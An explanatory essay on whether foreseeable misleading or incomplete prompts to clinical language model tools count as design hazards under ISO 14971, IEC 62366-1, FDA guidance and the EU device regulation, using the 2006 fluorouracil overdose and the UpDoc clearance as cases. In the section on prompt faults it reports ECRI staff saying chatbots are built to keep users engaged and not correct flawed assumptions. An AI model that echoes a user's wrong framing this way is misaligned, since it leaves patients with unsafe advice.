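# Should Foreseeable User Error Count as a Design Hazard for Clinical AI?

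## Medical device rules, and how language model tools fit them

A medical device is a product that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or preventing disease, and that does not work mainly through chemical action in the body, as a drug does. Thermometers, pacemakers and infusion pumps are devices, and so is some software, including phone apps that calculate insulin doses. Regulators use the term "software as a medical device" for a program that serves its medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. Much of the software in a hospital is not a device. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists US exemptions for administrative programs, patient records and some tools that advise clinicians.

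Most of the duties in device law fall on the manufacturer, the company that designs or makes the device, or has someone else make it, and sells it under its own name. For products that use generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content), the manufacturer is often not the company that trained the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained in a briefing for its outside advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), that an application developer usually adapts a general-purpose model that another company built. A start-up that builds a symptom checker on someone else's model would then be the manufacturer, and the model's developer normally would not.

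Intended use (called "intended purpose" in EU law) is what the manufacturer says the product is for, who should use it and where. It determines whether the product is a device and, largely, how strict the rules are. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and asks for more evidence as the class rises. UpDoc, an American diabetes app, has a narrow intended use. According to the clearance documents that the FDA (2025) published, it gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, on prescription, under a plan that a clinician has set. The FDA would treat an app that chose the treatment itself as a different product, even if it ran on the same code. But Harvard health lawyers, commenting on OpenAI's ChatGPT Health in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, argued that a company cannot escape FDA regulation merely by stating that its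 product is not for diagnosis.

### Law, standards and guidance

Five names recur in any discussion of device safety.

| Name | What it is | Force |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | The US agency that reviews and polices medical devices | Enforces binding statutes and regulations; also issues non-binding guidance |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | The EU's main device law, Regulation 2017/745 | Binding in every member state |
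| MHRA | The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Enforces the UK's binding device regulations; also issues guidance |
| ISO 14971 | The international standard on managing device risks | Voluntary |
| IEC 62366-1 | The international standard on usability engineering, which means designing and testing a device so that people can use it safely | Voluntary |

Companies must follow the law, but they can choose whether to follow a standard, which is a document that experts agree on through a body such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. In ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the third edition of ISO 14971, "shall" marks what a company must do to claim compliance with the standard, which is not the same as a legal requirement.

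Regulators give some standards extra weight by recognising them. A company that declares conformity with a standard on the FDA's list does not have to justify its method from scratch. The EU goes further. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The UK has a similar scheme of "designated" standards. A manufacturer may still prove safety another way, but it then has more to explain.

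Guidance is the regulator's advice on how to satisfy the law. The most relevant here is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), on designing devices around the people who use them. The FDA states on the first page that the document is not binding and that companies may take any other approach that satisfies the law. In practice, such advice carries weight. UpDoc's maker followed this guidance in its usability tests, and FDA reviewers counted the results in the app's favour in their *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

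A discussion paper ranks lower still. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) released one on generative AI devices. According to the agency's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy.

### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO 14971 distinguishes four terms that people often use interchangeably. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard. Harm is the injury or damage itself. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

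An infusion pump is a bedside machine that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate. When the drug is morphine, the hazard is an excess of it, which can stop a person breathing. Suppose a nurse means to set 5.0 millilitres an hour, misses the decimal point and sets 50. Once the pump starts, the patient is in a hazardous situation. If the patient stops breathing and their brain goes short of oxygen, that is harm. If the nurse spots the mistake within a minute and stops the pump, there was a hazardous situation but no harm, and the manufacturer still has something to fix.

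Under the standard, the manufacturer works through a cycle, which for the pump would go roughly like this:

1. It writes down the intended use and the misuse that it can reasonably foresee, then lists the hazards and the ways in which a patient could meet them. A missed decimal point belongs on the list.
2. It estimates the probability and the severity of each harm, and compares the result with limits that it set in advance. The standard requires objective limits but does not say how much risk is acceptable.
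3. It reduces the risks that are too high. The pump might refuse any morphine rate above a ceiling. Changing the design comes ahead of alarms, and alarms come ahead of warnings and training.
4. It checks that the fix works and judges what risk remains. It also asks whether the fix has created a new danger, since a hard ceiling could hold up a patient who really does need a large dose.
5. It keeps watching after the pump goes on sale, through complaints, incident reports and news of similar products, and reopens the analysis when something turns up.

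The second step is difficult for user errors. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA said that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and that people discover many such errors only by watching the device in use. It therefore told manufacturers to choose which errors to design out based on severity. This advice suits chatbots well, because manufacturers can seldom predict how often patients will forget to mention a particular drug.

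According to the same guidance, risk analysis traditionally dealt with sharp edges, heat, electricity, radiation and germs, most of which come from a part failing, regardless of who is using the device. The FDA asked companies to add use-related hazards, which arise from how people interact with a device. Its examples include a device that demands more than its users can manage, and one that people use in a way the manufacturer could have anticipated but did not.

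### What a language model changes

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes an answer by predicting one fragment at a time. The user gives it a prompt, which is whatever he or she types, says or uploads over one or more turns. The manufacturer usually adds instructions that the user never sees, and those are part of the product's design. A prompt is free text, so one patient can write three words and another can paste in ten years of records. Most products choose each fragment with a degree of randomness, so two people who ask the same thing may get different answers. The model also has no fixed set of functions, so one that explains a blood test will also suggest a diagnosis or comment on a prescription unless something stops it.

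In its 2024 briefing, the FDA said a chatbot could list possible diagnoses from a combination of symptoms and test results that never came up during development. It could also "hallucinate", or generate false content that looks authentic. When the limits of a tool's output are uncertain, the FDA may struggle to confirm the limits of the tool's intended use, on which its classification system depends.

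The FDA cleared UpDoc, an insulin app, by comparing it with an earlier one, Hygieia's d-Nav. Patients using d-Nav enter a glucose reading on a keypad, along with the occasion it belongs to (breakfast, say) and, under some treatment plans, the carbohydrates they are about to eat. UpDoc also has a keypad, but its users can talk or type to a conversational agent as well.

A form with numeric fields can require a plausible glucose number before it continues, and its designers can list nearly all the mistakes it still permits, such as swapped digits, the wrong meal or yesterday's reading. If a patient instead tells a language model agent that her sugar was fine this morning, she has made no typing error, but the software still has no number. It may ask for one, guess, or carry on without it, depending on choices the manufacturer made or failed to make. Nobody can list everything a patient might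 say. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledged that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, according to MedTech Dive.

### The question

Should the manufacturer of a clinical language model tool treat foreseeable misleading or incomplete prompts as a design hazard? "Design hazard" here means a risk that the manufacturer must look for and reduce through the design of the product, rather than relying on users to be careful. The term does not come from ISO 14971.

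Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what to take for a sore knee and does not mention the warfarin. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen, which raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin. Strictly speaking, the hazard is the unsuitable advice, not the prompt. The hazardous situation begins when he has the advice and no reason to doubt it, and the harm is the bleed. His omission is one of the events leading to that harm, as the missing decimal point was with the pump. ISO 14971 requires the pump's manufacturer to deal with the missing decimal point. The omission is a harder case, because everything he typed was true and the chatbot answered the question he asked.

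These rules cover what a manufacturer must do before and during sale. Courts use their own tests to decide who pays after an injury. A company can follow every step of ISO 14971 and still lose a lawsuit, and a clinician can be careless with a tool that was also badly designed. The question of foreseeable user error can also arise for products that some jurisdictions do not class as medical devices, since ISO allows companies to apply the same process to them.

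### Authorisations by late 2026

The FDA does not consider any device it has authorised to be generative AI-enabled. Reports on this conflict because the agency has cleared one device whose maker says it runs on language models.

In July 2025, *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found no language models. On 10 June 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that about 1,450 AI devices had been authorised and that none appeared to use generative AI. Fifteen days later, UpDoc (2026) announced clearance for what it called the first software device with patient-facing large language models.

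The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, and its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) database lists the device under K253281 as a drug dose calculator. The 510(k) is the usual American route for moderate-risk devices, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Neither the FDA's review nor the company's published summary mentions a language model or generative AI. Both describe a "Conversation Service" that talks to patients alongside a separate clinical service. Deterministic rules calculate the dose from the clinician's plan, so the same data always give the same dose, and the company may not change this when it updates the app. The law firm Steptoe interprets this as a language model handling the conversation and a locked algorithm handling the insulin. The consultancy Innolitics reached much the same view in *First FDA-Cleared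 AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), but could not yet tell whether the company's announcement referred to K253281 or a newer clearance. By August, its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cited K253281 as a cleared language model function without that caveat.

The government's denial came after all of these. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive, after the August discussion paper, that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which was generative AI-enabled.

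The FDA's definition may reconcile this with UpDoc. In 2024 the agency reserved "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and it may think that a model that only collects readings and relays instructions does not qualify. The FDA may instead have missed UpDoc in its count. It has built its public list of AI devices by looking for AI terms in documents such as the public summaries, and in 2025 it was still exploring how to tag products that contain language models. The definition seems the more likely explanation, but the agency's public records on UpDoc do not show which is correct.

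The FDA has given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to two other products. One is a patient-facing generative AI application from RecovryAI. The other is Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports, which received the status in late November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). A pilot scheme called TEMPO lets some companies gather real-world data without prior authorisation. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. General rules are further off. On 3 November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop its policy. FDA clearance has no legal force in the EU, where independent certifiers called notified bodies assess the riskier devices.

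UpDoc is therefore the closest thing to a precedent, but it avoids the hardest version of the question because the model probably never decides the dose. A smaller version remains. Innolitics described the main risk in such a design as "Will the model extract and route the right facts?" According to the company's summary, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover. The lock does not trigger if the patient never mentions the symptom.

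## Use error, foreseeable misuse and abnormal use

A patient who never mentions a symptom to an app may have forgotten it, thought it unimportant or deliberately withheld it. Device rules have three terms for using a device in ways the manufacturer did not intend: use error, reasonably foreseeable misuse and abnormal use. The terms come from separate documents and overlap, so one act can fall under two of them.

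### Three definitions

In its 2016 human factors guidance, the FDA defined a use error as a "user action or lack of action" that differed from what the manufacturer expected and led to a result that the user did not expect, that did not come solely from a device failure, and that caused or could cause harm. The nurse who sets a morphine pump to 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5.0 meets this definition, because the pump works correctly but runs faster than the nurse expects and could kill the patient.

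The International Electrotechnical Commission's usability standard, IEC 62366-1 (IEC, 2020), sets a slightly different test. Departing from the instructions counts as a use error only if the device then responds in a way that the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. The FDA's wording requires a result the user did not expect, so it is arguable whether someone has made a use error if she gets exactly the response she asked for and never learns that it was wrong for her.

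Under the IEC standard, an action that the user intended but got wrong is a use error unless it qualifies as abnormal use. Use errors also happen during "normal use", which means operating the device according to its instructions or, if it has none, according to generally accepted practice. For example, a nurse who follows every step when operating a pump but misreads one number has made a use error during normal use.

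The term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" comes from the risk management standard ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019), which defines it as use in a way that the manufacturer did not intend, "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The notes to the definition add that the user may be a lay person or a professional and that the misuse may be intentional or unintentional. The EU AI Act uses the same phrase with its own definition. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that advises device manufacturers, warns that "misuse" in the standards does not carry the suggestion of bad intentions that it has in ordinary English. It gives the example of a patient who shares a lancet, the small needle for drawing a drop of blood, with relatives although the instructions limit it to a single use.

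Nobody has clearly defined where predictable behaviour ends and unpredictable behaviour begins. The Johner Institute's rule of thumb is that manufacturers should treat anything people have done even once as foreseeable. Agarwal, who writes about ISO 14971 for practitioners, points out that what is reasonable or predictable can differ between countries, which makes the concept hard to apply for a company that sells worldwide.

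IEC defines abnormal use, the narrowest term, as a deliberate act or failure to act that goes against normal use and is also "beyond any further reasonable means" of control through the user interface. Its examples are recklessness, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. "User interface" has a broad meaning here. The FDA's 2016 definition included packaging, labels, training, alarms and the device's operating logic, as well as its screen and buttons.

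| Term | Did the user act deliberately? | Must the behaviour be predictable? | Must it be beyond reasonable control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use error | Sometimes, though the act went wrong | No | No |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Either way | Yes | No |
| Abnormal use | Yes | No | Yes, as far as the user interface goes |

ISO 14971 has no category of abnormal use, and IEC 62366-1 does not formally separate foreseeable from unforeseeable misuse. According to the Johner Institute, a patient who shares a lancet falls outside IEC 62366-1 because he knows the instruction not to share it and ignores it. The manufacturer must still address this risk under ISO 14971, because people predictably share lancets.

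### Why "use error" and not "user error"

Calling a mistake "user error" blames the user before anyone has examined the device. The term "use error" leaves the cause open, since the user may have been careless, the screen unreadable or the room dark. The 2016 guidance attributed some hazards to interface designs that cause users to misread, misunderstand or fail to act on what the device shows them. In the introduction to its standard, IEC wrote that errors caused by poor usability were a growing concern as devices grew more complicated and patients began to operate them.

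IEC has also stopped classifying errors by the user's mental process, as an earlier version of its usability standard did. The Johner Institute describes the arguments this caused, for instance over whether someone who entered a laboratory value in the wrong unit had not looked properly or had not known that there were two units. The institute concedes that the answer may affect which fix works best, but in both cases the device has accepted a wrong number and the patient faces the same danger.

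The FDA listed six situations that give rise to use-related hazards:

- The device demands more strength, perception or understanding than the user has.
- It works differently from how the user expects.
- The surroundings affect the device, and the user does not notice or understand this.
- The surroundings impair the user, as noise or poor light might.
- People use the device in a way that the manufacturer could have anticipated but did not consider.
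- The manufacturer did anticipate an inappropriate use, such as a bad habit, and could have reduced the risk, but did not.

Under this guidance, a manufacturer therefore has no excuse for missing a common mistake that it could have foreseen. The Johner Institute likewise warns companies not to dismiss something as unforeseeable merely because they did not foresee it.

Because the probability of a use error is so hard to determine, the FDA judges these hazards by severity, which in practice sets a threshold. If doing a task wrongly, or not doing it at all, could cause serious harm, the manufacturer should put the task through the full human factors process, including a validation test with representative users, however rare it expects the error to be. The agency counts "compromised medical care" as harm for this purpose. The drawback is that a very rare error and a daily one can receive the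 same attention if both could be fatal.

### The fluorouracil overdose of 2006

On 31 July 2006, a 43-year-old woman with advanced cancer of the upper throat went to a clinic in Alberta, Canada, for chemotherapy. She died 22 days later of an overdose. The cancer centre invited ISMP Canada, a non-profit that studies medication errors, to investigate, and the *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) reconstructed what had happened. The analysis leaves out names, but Medical News Today identified the patient as Denise Melanson, a teacher's assistant, and the hospital as the Cross Cancer Institute in Edmonton.

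Her doctor had ordered 5,250 mg of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, to run continuously over four days from a portable pump that she would wear at home. She also received a single 100 mg dose of another drug, cisplatin. The order gave the total dose and the number of days. The pump, an Abbott AIM Plus, needed a rate in millilitres per hour, so a nurse had to work it out:

5,250 mg ÷ 4 days ÷ 24 hours ÷ 45.57 mg per mL = 1.2 mL per hour

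The nurse left out the division by 24 and got 28.8, the volume for a whole day. The pharmacy's label on the bag seemed to confirm this because it displayed the 24-hour rate, 28.8, prominently, with the correct hourly rate in brackets after it. The nurse was new to the unit and had never given a four-day fluorouracil infusion, and 28.8 mL per hour was not unusual for other drugs there.

A second nurse, on the way to another task, came to check the settings, could not find a calculator, did the sum mentally and on paper, and agreed with the figure. Neither nurse made the rough estimate that a bag of about 130 mL running at about 30 mL per hour empties in roughly four hours, which would have exposed the error. The patient went back to her lodgings with instructions to return in four days. The pump beeped between 6:30 and 7 that evening, and she found the bag empty. The pump had delivered the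 drug 24 times too fast, and there was no antidote. The next morning, when she still felt well, she learned that the nurse wanted to apologise and sent word not to worry.

ISMP Canada looked beyond the arithmetic error and identified 16 causal factors, several of them in the design of the order, the label and the pump. The pump had no upper rate limit that would have blocked the entry. It also did not show how long the infusion would last at the chosen setting. Seeing "4 hours" on the screen would have let the nurses check the duration against the order. The pump's menu used "mL" for millilitres per hour and "container size" for total volume.

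ISMP Canada then tested whether other nurses would make the same mistake. In November 2006 a human factors engineer gave the same model of pump, with a fluorouracil bag and label, to nurses at a cancer clinic in Ontario. Six nurses took part in five runs, with a second nurse taking over one run when the first had to leave. They sat in an office with a calculator and a pad of paper. In three of the five runs the nurse entered incorrect data.

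One nurse set the pump to 28.8 mL per hour, exactly as in Alberta, and never noticed. When the tester's colleague, playing the second nurse, asked whether the rate was right, she said it was. She also said yes when asked whether 130 mL at 28.8 mL per hour made sense for a four-day infusion. Another nurse typed 28.8 into a field for milligrams per hour, said "oops" and corrected it. A third tried to enter 1.2 in the wrong mode, and the pump rejected it with a message that the minimum was 5 mg per hour. The pump could already reject an implausible number, but it had no equivalent check for a rate that was 24 times too high.

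Five runs are too few to estimate an error rate. None of the nurses had used this model before, and the tester gave hints when they got stuck. But the test did not need a rate to show that a trained nurse in a quiet room could repeat the error and then defend it under questioning, which is hard to attribute to one person's carelessness. Two of the nurses who struggled with the programming did not criticize the design afterwards, so interviews alone would have missed part of the problem.

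The history of similar accidents also bears on the FDA's preference for severity. ISMP Canada searched 231 incident reports and found seven earlier deaths, going back to 2000, from fluorouracil infused too fast. In one, staff had programmed 83.3 mL per hour instead of 83.3 mg per hour. The only patient known to have survived such an overdose had by chance received a third of the planned cisplatin. Staff in Alberta knew of few or no such accidents at their own hospital and regarded its systems as safe. An estimate of probability based on their experience would have been close to zero, but anyone who considered the effect of giving four days' worth of the drug in an afternoon would have recognized the severity.

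The idea that manufacturers should look for such mistakes was not new in 2006. The FDA's *Medical Device Use-Safety* (2000) had already brought human factors engineering into risk management. The Alberta analysis recommended that pump manufacturers build in software limits for chemotherapy drugs and display the duration of the infusion. However, many of its recommendations were for hospitals, and it was not a legal ruling against the pump's maker.

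### The order of risk controls

European law makes a similar approach compulsory. Section 3 of Annex I to the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards, evaluate the risks that arise during intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and eliminate or control those risks. Manufacturers must also revise their estimates as evidence comes in from devices on the market. The consultancy Emergo by UL noted in *The European MDR and Human Factors Engineering* (2020) that the previous directive had confined this analysis to intended use. Its examples of what companies might now have to consider included use by the wrong people and use on the wrong patients or body part.

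Section 4 sets out the controls "in the following order of priority":

1. Eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture.
2. Where appropriate, add protective measures, including alarms if necessary, against risks that the manufacturer cannot eliminate.
3. Provide safety information, such as warnings and contraindications, and training where appropriate.

Manufacturers must also tell users about any remaining risk, but they cannot use a warning in place of a safer design that was possible.

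Section 5 requires the manufacturer to reduce, as far as possible, the risks of use error that come from the device's ergonomic features and the environment in which people will use it. The manufacturer must also consider the knowledge, experience, education and training of the intended users and, where applicable, their medical and physical condition. If the product is for frightened or confused patients, the manufacturer must therefore consider their fear and confusion when designing it.

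Warnings and training come last because they work only if a person notices, understands and remembers them, and acts on them in time. A pump that blocks a lethal rate protects the patient even when the nurse is tired or new to the job. An alarm falls in between because it detects the danger by itself, but somebody still has to respond. ISMP Canada drew a comparison with cars that will not shift into drive unless the driver's foot is on the brake. Manufacturers added that interlock after fatal accidents, and it works without relying on anyone's memory. ISMP Canada wrote that staff education and new policies may be necessary but are not enough alone to make a change last.

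The Alberta hospital first responded by removing the misleading 24-hour rate from the pharmacy label and adding a third check and a brightly coloured extra label with the figures the nurse needed for the pump. When an observer later watched two nurses set up and check a fluorouracil infusion there, neither seemed to read the new label, and they took the rate from the pharmacy label instead. They had done nothing wrong, but the extra label gave no protection.

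Dobish, Greenall and Hyland (2007) report in *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident* that the Alberta Cancer Board went further. After considering how well different kinds of safety measure work, it chose to switch all its fluorouracil treatments to elastomeric pumps until electronic pumps with built-in safeguards became available. An elastomeric pump is a stretchy reservoir that squeezes the drug out at a preset rate, so a nurse cannot enter the wrong rate.

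This fix also carries a risk, because pumps of this type deliver drugs at different rates. One of the earlier deaths occurred in 2000, after someone put fluorouracil into the wrong elastomeric pump, which delivered 175 mL per hour instead of 2. The law allows for the drawbacks of safety measures, since under Section 2 of Annex I, reducing a risk "as far as possible" means reducing it without making the balance of benefit and risk worse.

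The programming error still occurs. Managed Healthcare Executive reported a 2015 case in which a young patient received 4,500 mg of fluorouracil within 2 hours instead of 46 from an incorrectly set pump. ISMP Canada (2021) conducted another analysis after reports of severe harm or death involving portable pumps.

### Three hard cases

The Johner Institute's example of abnormal use is a hospital technician who disables the safety alarms on a ventilator because they are distracting. The act is deliberate and breaks the rules, but it counts as abnormal use only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have done more through the interface to prevent it. For example, the manufacturer could let staff mute an alarm for two minutes before it sounds again, or make the alarm for a disconnected breathing tube impossible to turn off. If it has done neither, it is too early to call the act abnormal. People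 will predictably switch off an alarm that sounds all day for no reason, and the false alarms are themselves a defect to fix. Cutting the wire to the speaker is much more likely to count as abnormal use.

**Off-label use** is use for a purpose or a group of patients outside the intended use. A doctor may choose it responsibly, judging that the patient would be worse off without the device. The Johner Institute, answering a reader, classed it as abnormal use that is also reasonably foreseeable misuse. That is plausible when the practice is already common, but not in every case. The institute's own example of unforeseeable misuse is a surgeon who uses a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental microsurgery on the nervous system. A manufacturer that receives reports of the same off-label use month after month cannot call it unforeseeable, even if the instructions don't permit it.

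IEC gives deliberate disregard of safety information as an example of abnormal use, but most people who ignore the instructions do not fit that description. Someone who never opened the manual has not deliberately disregarded a warning she has not seen, and manufacturers know that many people never open it. If she then gets a result she did not expect, that is a use error. It is harder to classify a user who read the warning, understood it and carried on. An article carried by Medtec China describes a relative who changes the settings on a patient's ventilator, knowing that only a technologist should. The article argues that even this is not abnormal use, because a login screen would easily stop her.

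### The "controllability" clause

These cases all depend on whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done more, and that part of the definition has drawn criticism. It can look circular, because a manufacturer need not control abnormal use through the interface, and an act is abnormal only if the manufacturer cannot reasonably control it that way. The category was meant to limit the manufacturer's work, but the manufacturer has to do that work before it knows whether the category applies. The Johner Institute does not call the clause circular, but says the reason for including it "remains a secret of the standards committees".

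Most of this has a good answer. The clause prevents a manufacturer from dismissing a problem by citing the user's motives. Without it, any deliberate breach of the instructions would be out of scope, even one that a simple lock would prevent. The clause lets a manufacturer call a use abnormal only after it has looked for controls and found no other reasonable ones. The word "further" in IEC's text supports this reading, since it implies that the manufacturer has already taken some steps.

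Abnormal use does not end the manufacturer's duties either. Under another note in the IEC standard, the manufacturer must still consider risk controls outside the user interface. ISO 14971 also covers intentional misuse if it is predictable. The Johner Institute's view that foreseeable abnormal use still belongs in the risk analysis fits the two standards better than the position in Emergo by UL's 2020 article, which described abnormal use as generally out of scope because nobody can control it. That description holds only for usability engineering.

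Neither standard specifies how much effort or money is "reasonable". The manufacturer first judges whether its own efforts were reasonable, and regulators and courts may later disagree.

The article in Medtec China also complained that IEC's categories leave a gap. The relative at the ventilator fits neither normal use, because she is breaking the rules, nor abnormal use, because a login would stop her. The article warned that companies would treat such cases as outside their responsibility. It called for IEC to drop the idea of normal use and to confine abnormal use to abuse, closer to the FDA's 2016 text. IEC's note that an intended but erroneous action is a use error unless it is abnormal use closes some of the gap, though it is hard to call the relative's choice an error if she knew exactly what she was doing. ISO 14971 still covers her action as foreseeable misuse.

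### The FDA's revision of August 2026

The FDA, by contrast, issued a revised version of its human factors guidance on 3 August 2026, the first since 2016. The 2016 text described abnormal use as an intentional act or omission reflecting "violative or reckless use or sabotage" that interface design could not reasonably control. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the new definition requires that the user knowingly broke with normal use, by act or omission, and that the manufacturer had no other reasonable way to control the risk through the interface. This is close to IEC's wording. The revision also adds definitions of other terms, including normal use, harm, residual risk and use-related risk analysis.

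Research Collective and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) both describe the revision as aligning terminology without changing the agency's core expectations. Neither mentions a change to the definition of use error.

The new wording could still affect borderline cases. The definition no longer mentions recklessness or sabotage, so an ordinary deliberate departure from the instructions can now meet its first half. The controllability clause keeps such a departure within the manufacturer's responsibility, so the clause matters more than it did in 2016. To call a user's behaviour abnormal, a company has to show that it had no reasonable way left to prevent the harm through labels, training, alarms or the device's own logic.

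## Is a misleading or incomplete prompt a use error?

IEC and ISO settled the current wording of their definitions in 2020 and 2019, before millions of people were asking chatbots about their symptoms, so the definitions apply to prompts only by analogy. How a prompt is classified often depends on what the tool did before the user typed. A prompt fault is a prompt that omits, distorts or wrongly frames something the tool needs to answer safely, even if the person who wrote it was honest and careful.

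### Seven kinds of prompt fault

IEC divides normal use into correct use and use errors. In the table below, "normal use" on its own means correct use.

| Prompt fault | Example | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted fact | A man on warfarin asks what to take for a sore knee and does not mention the warfarin. | Normal use if the tool never asked about medicines; use error if it asked and he left them out | He followed the only instruction he had, which was to describe his problem. |
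| False fact | A mother types her child's weight in pounds into a chat that works in kilograms. | Use error | She meant to give the right weight, and the tool calculates the wrong dose. |
| Leading or minimising framing | A man with pressure in his chest asks which antacid is best for "a bit of heartburn". | Normal use | People usually describe a symptom together with their own explanation of it. |
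| Ambiguous description | A woman writes that she "doubled up" on her tablets, which could mean two tablets or two days' doses. | Normal use, unless she was answering a precise question | She knows what she means, and nothing has told her that the tool does not. |
| Copied error from a record | A doctor pastes in a letter that wrongly lists no allergies. | Normal use; pasting another patient's letter would be a use error | The doctor copied correctly, and the mistake was already in the letter. |
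| Question outside the tool's purpose | A user of an insulin app asks whether a mole looks cancerous. | Foreseeable misuse | The manufacturer did not intend it, but a box that accepts any text predictably attracts it. |
| Deliberate deception | A man invents a history of pain so that the tool will support his request for opioids. | Foreseeable misuse; abnormal use only if no reasonable control remains | He acts on purpose, but manufacturers know that some people do this. |

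Device engineers would recognise the mother's mistake, since people have long entered laboratory values in the wrong unit. A form can print "kg" beside the box, but a chatbot has to ask which unit the user means.

The heartburn prompt is harder to classify because the man's theory and the tool's behaviour both contribute to a bad answer. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* (2026), ECRI staff said that developers design language models to keep users engaged, not to challenge or correct flawed assumptions in their prompts. If so, a man who mentions heartburn is likely to get advice about heartburn, whereas a nurse on a telephone helpline would ask where the pain was. "Misuse" fairly describes asking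 a general chatbot about chest pain when its maker does not offer it for health care, but the word fits badly when the product is a symptom checker that invites people to describe their chest pain.

Lying to a tool is deliberate, but that alone does not make it abnormal use. According to the Johner Institute, IEC wrote its usability standard with a "good user" in mind, who forgets things, loses concentration or misunderstands the device, while ISO 14971 also covers a "bad user" who predictably ignores instructions. A woman who drinks heavily but reports two glasses of wine a week does not quite fit either description, because she means no harm but knows her answer is false. A manufacturer can expect such answers and make them less common, for instance by having the tool explain why the amount matters before it asks. Her answer is therefore not abnormal use under IEC's test, because the manufacturer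 could still reasonably reduce the risk through the interface. A man who forges hospital letters to get past a check the manufacturer has already built comes much closer to abnormal use.

The question about the mole may fall into the gap in IEC's terms described in the Medtec China article, which also places unexpected off-label use there. But it would be hard to call the question unexpected when the app accepts any sentence. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA told manufacturers to evaluate foreseeable misuse as far as possible, including use by people they did not design the device for.

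### The argument in premises

ISO 14971 requires a risk file, which is the manufacturer's record of hazards, risks and controls. The argument for including prompt faults in it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Use errors give rise to use-related hazards, and manufacturers have to analyse and control those hazards.
2. A person who types or speaks a prompt is operating the device's user interface.
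3. Some prompt faults meet the definition of a use error.
4. Those prompt faults therefore belong in the risk file.

Hardly anyone disputes that manufacturers have to deal with use errors. The file has to cover the events that lead to harm as well as the hazards, so the man's omission belongs in it even if it is strictly an event and not a hazard.

A manufacturer does not have to prevent every careless prompt. The FDA wrote in the 2022 draft of *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, which it finalised in May 2026, that eliminating all use-related risks may be neither necessary nor practical. A manufacturer can leave a risk in the file if it gives its reasons for accepting it.

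### Is a medical history device operation?

The premise that prompting counts as operating the interface is more contested. A doctor might say that the man's account of his knee and his tablets is a medical history. Patients have always given incomplete histories, and nobody calls that misuse of a medical device.

Unlike a stethoscope, a chatbot processes the history, and for most users the text box is the only control. In the FDA's 2016 description of how people use devices, the user acts, the device receives the input and responds, and the user considers the response and may begin another cycle. A chat fits that description closely. The revised guidance of August 2026 fits a chat even better because, according to Research Collective, it defines a task as one or more interactions with a device to achieve a desired result.

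The FDA has also long treated supplying clinical information as a task. The 2016 guidance divides the use of a hand-held glucose meter into seven tasks. One is putting a drop of blood on the test strip, and the last two are interpreting the reading and deciding what to do. The blood carries information about the patient, and a user can make a mistake in applying it, much as a user can make a mistake in typing a list of medicines.

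The doctor's objection is still partly right, because an interface can influence what people tell it but not what they know. Someone whose pharmacy put the wrong label on the bottle will report the wrong drug to any tool, however well it phrases the question. The IEC drew a similar boundary in its notes on use error, which the MHRA's *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (2021) reproduces, by stating that a patient's unexpected physical response is not by itself a use error. It seems reasonable to say the same of a false belief that no question could have corrected, though the manufacturer can still list it as a foreseeable event.

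### Is there a correct prompt to depart from?

The nurse in Alberta should have entered 1.2 millilitres per hour but entered 28.8, whereas there is no one correct sentence for asking about a sore knee. Wording also affects the answer in ways the user cannot see. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Risks associated with use in health and care services* warns that answers can vary with the exact wording of a question, and that imprecise queries or too little context can produce wrong ones. The directorate lists this under inadequate competence in talking to language models, which treats it as the user's problem. If there is no correct prompt, it is unfair to attribute the problem to the user or to call a prompt a use error.

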